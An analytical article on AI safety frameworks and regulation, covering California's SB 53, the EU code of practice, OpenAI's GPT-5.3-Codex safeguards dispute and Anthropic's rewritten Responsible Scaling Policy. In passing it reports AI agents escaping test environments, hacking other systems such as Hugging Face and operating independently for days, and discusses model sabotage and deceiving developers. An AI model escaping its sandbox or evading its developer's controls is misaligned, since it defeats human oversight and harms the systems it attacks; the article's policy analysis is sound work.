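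That office may matter more than the wording. It can make rules and, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, require developers to submit their frameworks. If its rules ever cover what a detailed description must contain, the office would have some say in how specific a threshold has to be. But the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office will therefore have fewer independent sources of information about whether a company's account is true.

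### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets stricter requirements for thresholds than either American law does.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company must therefore always have a next tier defined, which is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped from its policy in March 2025.

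The company also sets criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and it may release a model only if every systemic risk meets them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This requirement would not have allowed the blanks in OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, but a company could still set a generous criterion if it wrote it down early enough.

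The most unusual requirement is that signatories estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range or a set of probabilities, and a wrong estimate is not a breach. But a company that expects to reach the next tier in nine months has in effect stated how long it has to build the safeguards, and a regulator can ask how the work is going. METR (2025) published a template for companies, based mainly on the chapter, with example language, placeholders and a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

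*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, explains that signatories must reassess their framework at least every 12 months. Before putting each model on the market, they must also send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

For the first year, the Commission had little power to act on these documents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a far larger penalty than California's. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed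 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

### One sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of a framework's legal force came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

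The dispute concerns one entry in a table where OpenAI describes the capability for each threshold, the risk it creates, and the safeguards. In one sentence of the safeguards entry for High cyber capability, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale deployment inside the company and cites an appendix on how to meet that standard.

The Midas Project reads the safeguard requirement as covering every model rated High for cybersecurity that OpenAI uses widely inside the company. GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model, and OpenAI didn't appear to have the safeguards.

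OpenAI relied on the neighbouring column, where the passage about a model getting round the company's own controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy roughly as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a major cyberattack. OpenAI argued that the safeguard exists to address a risk that only models with long-range autonomy pose. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so by this reasoning the framework required nothing further.

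The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because the entry already contains one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the drafters could easily have added another. OpenAI's reading fits the table's design, because the last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and a reader might expect each safeguard to apply under the same conditions as its risk. The framework also lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response" when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if every High cyber model already needed the safeguards, though it would still add something for models that are High in biology.

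The appendix cited in the sentence allows OpenAI to meet the standard by showing that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously, so a model that plainly cannot act alone would pass on either reading. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading, it could proceed as long as it had not concluded that the model was autonomous.

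OpenAI would have struggled to show this. In the model's system card, the report published with the release, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests. It was monitoring staff use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model was better at working on its own through long tasks. American government testers saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But when Irregular, a security company, separately tested it on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

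OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity partly because it "cannot rule out" that level of capability, but for autonomy it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the capability. Its caution about cybersecurity is hard to reconcile with its more relaxed approach to autonomy, especially since the autonomy assessment determined whether a legal duty applied.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only together with long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". However, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the document came out in April 2025, had already treated the wording as unclear. It lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cyber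 models but adds "probably", and a footnote says that they might apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear".

This supports OpenAI's reading of the sentence but doesn't justify its conduct. The problem had been visible to outsiders for ten months, and under SB 53 OpenAI could easily have fixed it by rewriting the entry before the release and publishing a justification. Instead it explained its intended meaning in a note to the system card and promised to clarify the framework later. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law basically required only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

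The question has no official answer. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. If the state sued, OpenAI's good faith might not be enough to defend it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect OpenAI's claim to have complied. But the clause that penalises a company for not following its framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the sentence meant.

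The argument about autonomy changed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In a second article for Fortune, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet any sensible test of long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The incident involved newer models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. But it shows how quickly a company's models can stop qualifying for an exemption that depends on a capability the company cannot reliably measure.

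### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to the laws by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It sets out tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage or loss of control, and covers security and incident response. The cyberattack tiers were new, since Anthropic's voluntary policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time. Anthropic kept that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. It could therefore rewrite the policy in February 2026 without automatically changing its California framework.

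OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. But it designated the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
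|---|---|---|
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Manipulation | Left to other company policies | Covered, but with no tiers defined |
| Loss of control | Spread over several categories, mostly for research | Three tiers, largely "exploratory" |
| A model reaches the top level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
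| High cyber capability, used internally | The disputed safeguards against misalignment | No equivalent sentence |
| Revisions | Yearly review, no deadline for publishing changes | Yearly assessment, material changes and reasons published within 30 days |

The new document makes some substantive additions. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Every six months it will decide whether to update the report on its most capable models, unless their abilities have not materially changed, a better model is due within a month, or they count as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework has no comparable schedule for models already in use. If OpenAI finds it has not followed the code, it will draw up a plan to fix this.

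The tiers add very little. Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons and cyberattacks repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, and Tier 1 covers the weaker models that OpenAI had stopped classifying in 2025. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but none includes a score. The document also doesn't estimate when a model might reach a higher tier. If OpenAI has made the forecast the EU code asks for, it is in the fuller, unpublished version.

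The legal document leaves out some of the firmest promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework attaches particular requirements to each threshold, while the legal document commits OpenAI in general terms to "appropriate" safeguards. It mentions that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out, but as an example of past caution, not as a rule for the future. It also says that outside experts "may" contribute, but does not require their involvement.

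The most important omission is the commitment to halt development. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now said which document is its framework. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would be breaking a promise that appears only in the other document. California could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that would be a harder case to make, and the good-faith exception would apply.

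### Does legal force make promises vaguer?

A company that can be penalized for breaking its framework, but not for writing a weak one, has a reason to write a weak one. Its lawyers will prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a list, and "may" to "will". The opposing argument is that voluntary promises were never worth much, and that a modest promise a company keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it breaks. According to the 2025 critique, for example, OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise of outside audits.

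OpenAI's new document appears to support the first argument. The text the company named for regulators in May omits both the sentence that got it into trouble in February and the promise to halt. OpenAI has not said that legal risk was the reason, and there is an innocent explanation, since a document written to satisfy a law will naturally contain what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework also remains public. But the omissions have the same effect on what California can enforce, whatever OpenAI's motive.

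Legal risk cannot explain the whole trend, however. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Google DeepMind had begun to loosen its wording in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law.

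The fines in California are also too small to have much effect in either direction. If a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of having to break a specific promise once, its expected fine is $100,000, even assuming the state always finds out and imposes the $1 million maximum. That is trivial next to the cost of delaying a major model. The state might count several violations, but the more serious consequences are probably an investigation, publicity and possible interest from other regulators. Those consequences are real, and OpenAI did publicly explain its reading and assert that it had complied, which it had much less reason to do when nobody could take it to court.

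A law can make a company keep a promise only if someone can tell when the company has broken it. It is easy to check whether OpenAI published a changelog within 30 days, but very hard to check whether it "sufficiently" minimised a risk. So the second argument seems right about dates and documents, and the first seems right about safeguards, where companies have the most to lose from being specific. The EU may do better, because its code requires measurable tiers and the Commission can now examine the models itself, though much depends on whether the Commission insists that the tiers be measurable.

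Writing detailed rules into the law also leaves gaps, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. SB 53 has precise rules for reporting incidents, but they cover only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and those in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, partly because it happened during a safety evaluation. But the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception. Even if that exclusion did not apply, the state would have to show that the models had used deception and that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished.

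### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would move some of these decisions to the federal government. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, surveyed the bills that month and reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

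The federal proposals differ in how much they would leave to companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would probably keep writing their own thresholds, though a regulator could step in when a model looked dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the regulator would decide what risk is acceptable. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would be the first American thresholds of this kind set by the government rather than the developer, although most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

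## Anthropic's move away from fixed levels, February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher. Earlier versions required the company to have safeguards in place for each new level of capability before it went further. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

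Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them pauses to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

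### One table, two standards

The new policy has four thresholds. The first covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers help with new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third covers models that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For each threshold, a table lists Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns.

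For known weapons, Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation. It will keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects to meet the recommendation. The gap is much wider for new weapons. Anthropic recommends that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to steal a model or reliably get around its safeguards, which would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. This plan could fall well short of the recommendation, because Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop attackers other than states.

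Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. It wrote that a specific list of controls for future capabilities is "overly rigid", and it now uses the term ASL only for protections it already has. This continues the change of October 2024, when the company replaced its prespecified tests with an affirmative case. But in 2024 Anthropic had to make its case before going on, while it only recommends the strong argument. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like and would prefer outside bodies to decide, but until such bodies exist, each company judges its own argument.

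Anthropic also made some promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it clearly leads the field with a model at the highest threshold, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument for safety. If every competitor with such a model has a strong safety argument, it will match their safeguards and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a pair of posts from April 2026, Mowshowitz pointed out that the list leaves out the most likely case, which is a close rival with worse safeguards.

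Anthropic kept much of the old governance, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for anonymous reports of breaches, the yearly outside review of its procedures and the rule that the board must approve changes to the policy. The officer still has to approve relevant decisions about development and release. But the policy no longer specifies any finding that would require anyone to refuse approval, except in the scenarios involving competitors. Anthropic also dropped the rule, in place since 2023, that a fourfold rise in effective compute triggered new tests.

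### Karnofsky's case against the old levels

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that people had set the required safeguards for each level by working out in the abstract what would make the risk from a capability low, without settling whether a company could meet the requirements in time. Karnofsky had supported this approach, assuming that companies would push back against anything impossible and would eventually "figure something out" if time ran short.

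Karnofsky's evidence is how differently the goals turned out. The jailbreak resistance ASL-3 required was hard but possible. ASL-3 security was either fairly easy or unrealistic, depending on who was reading it, and the goals for ASL-4 and ASL-5 were far from achievable. This shows that the method was unreliable, but the same method also produced the jailbreak goal, which Karnofsky writes only "turned out" to be achievable. A company that set only goals it knew it could reach might have aimed lower.

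Karnofsky then argues that Anthropic could not have met the higher goals in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by states once they did. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar.

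Karnofsky and Anthropic both quote RAND's judgement that its highest security level, level 5, is "currently not possible". Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. For the upper AI research threshold, the old policy required at least ASL-4 security. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) treat ASL-4 security as equivalent to RAND's level 4 (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum, but RAND's judgement about level 5 does not show that the minimum was out of reach.

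The company had also been more optimistic in public. In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the change, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment" and planning. It had not yet defined ASL-4, so the basis for this belief at the higher levels is unclear.

Even so, Karnofsky is probably right. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harsher critics, had argued for years that no company could keep out state-backed hackers without drastic measures. Anthropic's later experience is mixed. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, one such measure, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", according to Anthropic (2026). This was faster progress than it had expected, but it is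 still far from being able to keep out state-backed hackers.

Karnofsky next describes pressure to find that models had not crossed a threshold. Declaring that a model had reached one of the upper thresholds would have meant a pause or slowdown. He expected that to hurt the company badly and do the public little good, because the evidence would not have persuaded anyone else to stop. He reports experiencing this pressure himself but gives no case in which it changed a decision. His testimony deserves some weight, because an employee has little reason to invent such pressure.

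Karnofsky's argument could also support the opposite conclusion. A commenter, aysja, replied that if a company is under this much pressure to misjudge its own models, it may be unfit to govern itself. Removing the pause would also leave the commercial pressure in place. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance anyone feels to admit a mistake, and that this does not imply a failure of governance. That answer seems too quick, since the pressure he had described came from the consequences a finding would have for the company. Anthropic could have let someone who did not face those consequences make the finding, but it chose to reduce the consequences instead.

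Karnofsky's remaining complaint is about wasted effort. He argues that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they work to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. His main example, the limit on outgoing data, is more a disagreement about priorities than gaming the rules. A better example is the share of staff working on security, which Anthropic had treated as a target. Such cases are a reason to choose figures carefully, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, which contained no figure to game.

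Karnofsky concludes that the old table of levels was meant to serve three purposes: showing the world what safety would require, giving the company a framework for assessing risk in public, and pushing staff to build safeguards. Version 3.0 handles these separately, through the industry recommendations, the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap respectively. He wants the Roadmap's goals to be ambitious but achievable, and gives the example of running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record.

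This is persuasive about how to motivate staff, but the pause was the rule for what would happen if the company missed its target, not a target itself. A runner trying to beat a personal best has no equivalent rule. Karnofsky answers that no leading company would really have paused for long under such a policy, so admitting this does limited harm. He also thinks that pausing alone in 2026 would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and has a private document about them, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough to make a promise.

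It would have been easier for Anthropic to keep its levels and define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them. This would have looked much more like continuity, but the result would have been worse. Anthropic rejected the option because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

### What Anthropic had promised

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced its policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework", though one that would evolve. It was more emphatic in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British government's proposals for AI safety, where it called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. The May 2025 version still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

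The policy always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but from version 2.0 Anthropic could use it if a careless rival was about to pass a threshold, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Williams and Freund point out that this clause, though in a footnote, made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, with an exception that let it lower them if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

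Anthropic made the change by amending the policy, as it had always had the power to do, rather than by invoking the escape clause. An amendment required the board's approval and a published record of the changes. The escape clause applied only if a rival had been careless, and Anthropic would have had to admit the danger openly and appeal to the American government.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka complains that in the meantime Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He writes that at various events they also told him Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He says people who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI relied on this, telling him that China would not simply steal it, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that.

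Habryka's best written evidence is an older exchange with Evan Hubinger. A critic had complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause and suggested that the critic had not read the document. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger wrote that his reply had described what the text required and had not claimed that the text would never change. He added that people should now have less faith in such policies, because their value had always depended on governments turning them into regulation.

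Habryka was not satisfied, and compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger is right that a reader could find the conditions for a pause in the text. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and that depended on whether its leaders would keep the text once it became burdensome.

Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and would never have agreed that only the details could change. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the stories of broken promises, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who had relied on it. He could not recall encountering such a promise himself. Habryka exempted him from the complaint, writing that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent about this over the years.

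Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in the first of the two posts. Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example, but he also wrote that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. According to Thomas, no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was or what would follow from breaking one.

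Anthropic did the most to turn a conditional policy into a fixed promise. It put the commitment to pause at the front of its documents and the broader exception in a footnote, and some of its staff mentioned only the commitment. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression this gave. The people who designed these policies contributed too, by relying on escape clauses that few readers would remember. Many readers also wanted the promise to be firm. Mowshowitz says people worried about AI had accepted the policy as a compromise, in which Anthropic could keep building more capable models for now because it would stop if it could not do so safely.

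Readers had good reason to treat version 1.0 as binding, since its exception covered almost only emergencies. After October 2024, a careful reader should have been less sure that the policy was binding. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

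The Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most with a target date. The first list dates from February 2026. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments. It may change them, but will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped.

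| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; Anthropic judged both "broadly achieved" in October |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish ambitious proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete as of 8 July |
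| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
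| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new items added |

The jailbreak goal is the best example in favor of this approach. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with outsiders who had been paid to find weaknesses in the company's biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The comparison did not cover chemical weapons, which were also part of the goal, and Anthropic did the judging. But Anthropic had stated the test in advance, and the result is specific enough for others to question.

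The Constitution goal went less well, and Anthropic retired it 18 days after the target date. Anthropic had kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it, but had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine use of a new process for checking training data, because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping that check was sensible, and is the kind of flexibility Karnofsky wanted. But Anthropic did not replace the goal, so in October the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas.

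Anthropic also delayed a moonshot project to explore how the company would work under extreme security. On 5 May, it moved its deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that it could concentrate on the long list of ordinary improvements. In October, it counted the project as broadly achieved, although it had done little on physical security. Critics would have looked for a breach under the old policy, but this time Anthropic 

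had given a dated explanation that readers could assess for themselves.

The Roadmap goals set new dates and, to some extent, a new checklist. In the row for automated research, Anthropic's highest threshold, the company's own plan consists largely of these goals, such as the moonshot projects, the central records and the jailbreak testing. Anthropic had found lists of controls overly rigid, but this plan is largely a list too. Its items mostly commit Anthropic to doing work, whereas an ASL standard described a degree of protection that the work had to achieve. Anthropic can therefore complete every item and still not know whether the model is safe enough.

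The Roadmap's dates also stay fixed if progress speeds up, whereas an if-then commitment falls due earlier. Anthropic thought its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but the target for its broadest security goal is July of that year. It expected to have finished most of its other goals by the time such a model arrived. The old policy would have required Anthropic to delay a model that arrived early until the security was ready, but the Roadmap does not.

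Karnofsky replies that staff cooperated mainly because leaders had publicly backed a goal, and missing it would be embarrassing and would count in performance reviews, more than because they feared a pause. He admits that this incentive is weaker than the threat of having to stop training, and is only relatively optimistic that more realistic goals will make up for it. Eight months of results give his view some support, but most of the goals completed so far needed far less cooperation across the company than the remaining security and monitoring goals.

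### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, the same intervals it used for testing in 2023 and 2024. Each report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, including those doing large-scale research on their own. Anthropic must set out the threats, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also say where its practice has departed from the previous report.

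If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the rules cover the model. The policy gives no figure for "significantly more capable", so the company again decides when the duty applies.

If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The rule keeps part of the old escape clause, including the admission of danger, and adds a real check, but it does not presume that the company would otherwise stop.

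Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model at the highest threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition applies, and its executives, board or Trust decide on the second. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may come more than a month after the executives have approved the report. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are scarce, and that an unreasonable one could do damage that Anthropic would struggle to counter without revealing secrets. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower, and says the company set it this high partly because it ran short of time. Anthropic had already voluntarily begun seeking a review of its first report.

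He also thinks reports that cannot block anything are easier to write honestly, because an author who knows that a bad conclusion will halt the company has a reason to avoid it. This is plausible, but it means the reports can be candid largely because so little depends on them.

### Two verdicts from outside

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, then changed their minds. As they see it, Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third choice because pausing would have left Anthropic behind, and planning to use the escape clause would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for internal models, and note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

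They have nearly as many worries. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that admitting to such risks in a report would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worry that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They suggest some promises Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. These suggestions weaken their case for the three choices, because Anthropic could have dropped the requirements it could not meet and kept a firm condition for release wherever it could meet one.

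Mowshowitz agrees that abandoning a promise openly is better than quietly breaking it later. But he regards the change as a broken promise, and concludes that Anthropic's experiment in binding itself is over. He thinks the company should now describe its intentions and stop using the word "commitment". He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever accepts a long and costly pause.

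In the second post, Mowshowitz judges the policy as though it were new. He likes the attention to sabotage and the role for the board and the Trust. His main objection is to the strong argument, because a company can always persuade itself if enough depends on it. He writes that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. He also fears that a company with no duty to pause will lose the practical ability to pause. He finds the plans for automated research inadequate because they deal mainly with theft, misuse and faults that testers can already observe, and barely address a model that rapidly improves itself.

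The two assessments differ mostly over how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, so they count its removal as a modest loss and the new reports as a gain. Mowshowitz valued the levels because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken its commitments. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, supports both sides. Painter liked the public reports and goals, but worried that without a fixed line the danger could rise slowly without any single moment raising an alarm.

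## Defining and declaring the AI research threshold, April to November 2026

Anthropic had the most trouble with the automated research threshold, one of four in its rewritten policy. The threshold applies to research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and easiest to assess. Even so, it changed the test twice within five months, and in November it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

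### Two rewordings

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if Anthropic judged it able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. This definition kept the idea behind the 2024 threshold but dropped its thousandfold figure.

Readers noticed that the phrase could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles what each researcher gets done. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. It also replaced the fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024 with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and added a second way to reach the threshold, by having models that could replace its research staff. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy,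 but the policy's changelog more accurately describes "some substantive changes" in this threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, reworded the threshold again. Somebody had asked whether Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, but much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It also said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

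### The final test

The July test can be written as a formula:

**Threshold met = S or (R and C and T)**

- **S (substitution):** Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost.
- **R (rate):** Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
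- **C (cause):** It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- **T (trend):** If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In version 3.1, R had only the first comparison, and T required only that the trend *could* lead to greater acceleration. T is a separate condition from C, because in the changelog Anthropic treats a trend that is not accelerating as a reason to say no. A reader might otherwise take T as a consequence of C, since Anthropic joins the two with the words "such that".

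The second comparison in R is an improvement because it uses Anthropic's past record, which an outsider with access could check. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI.

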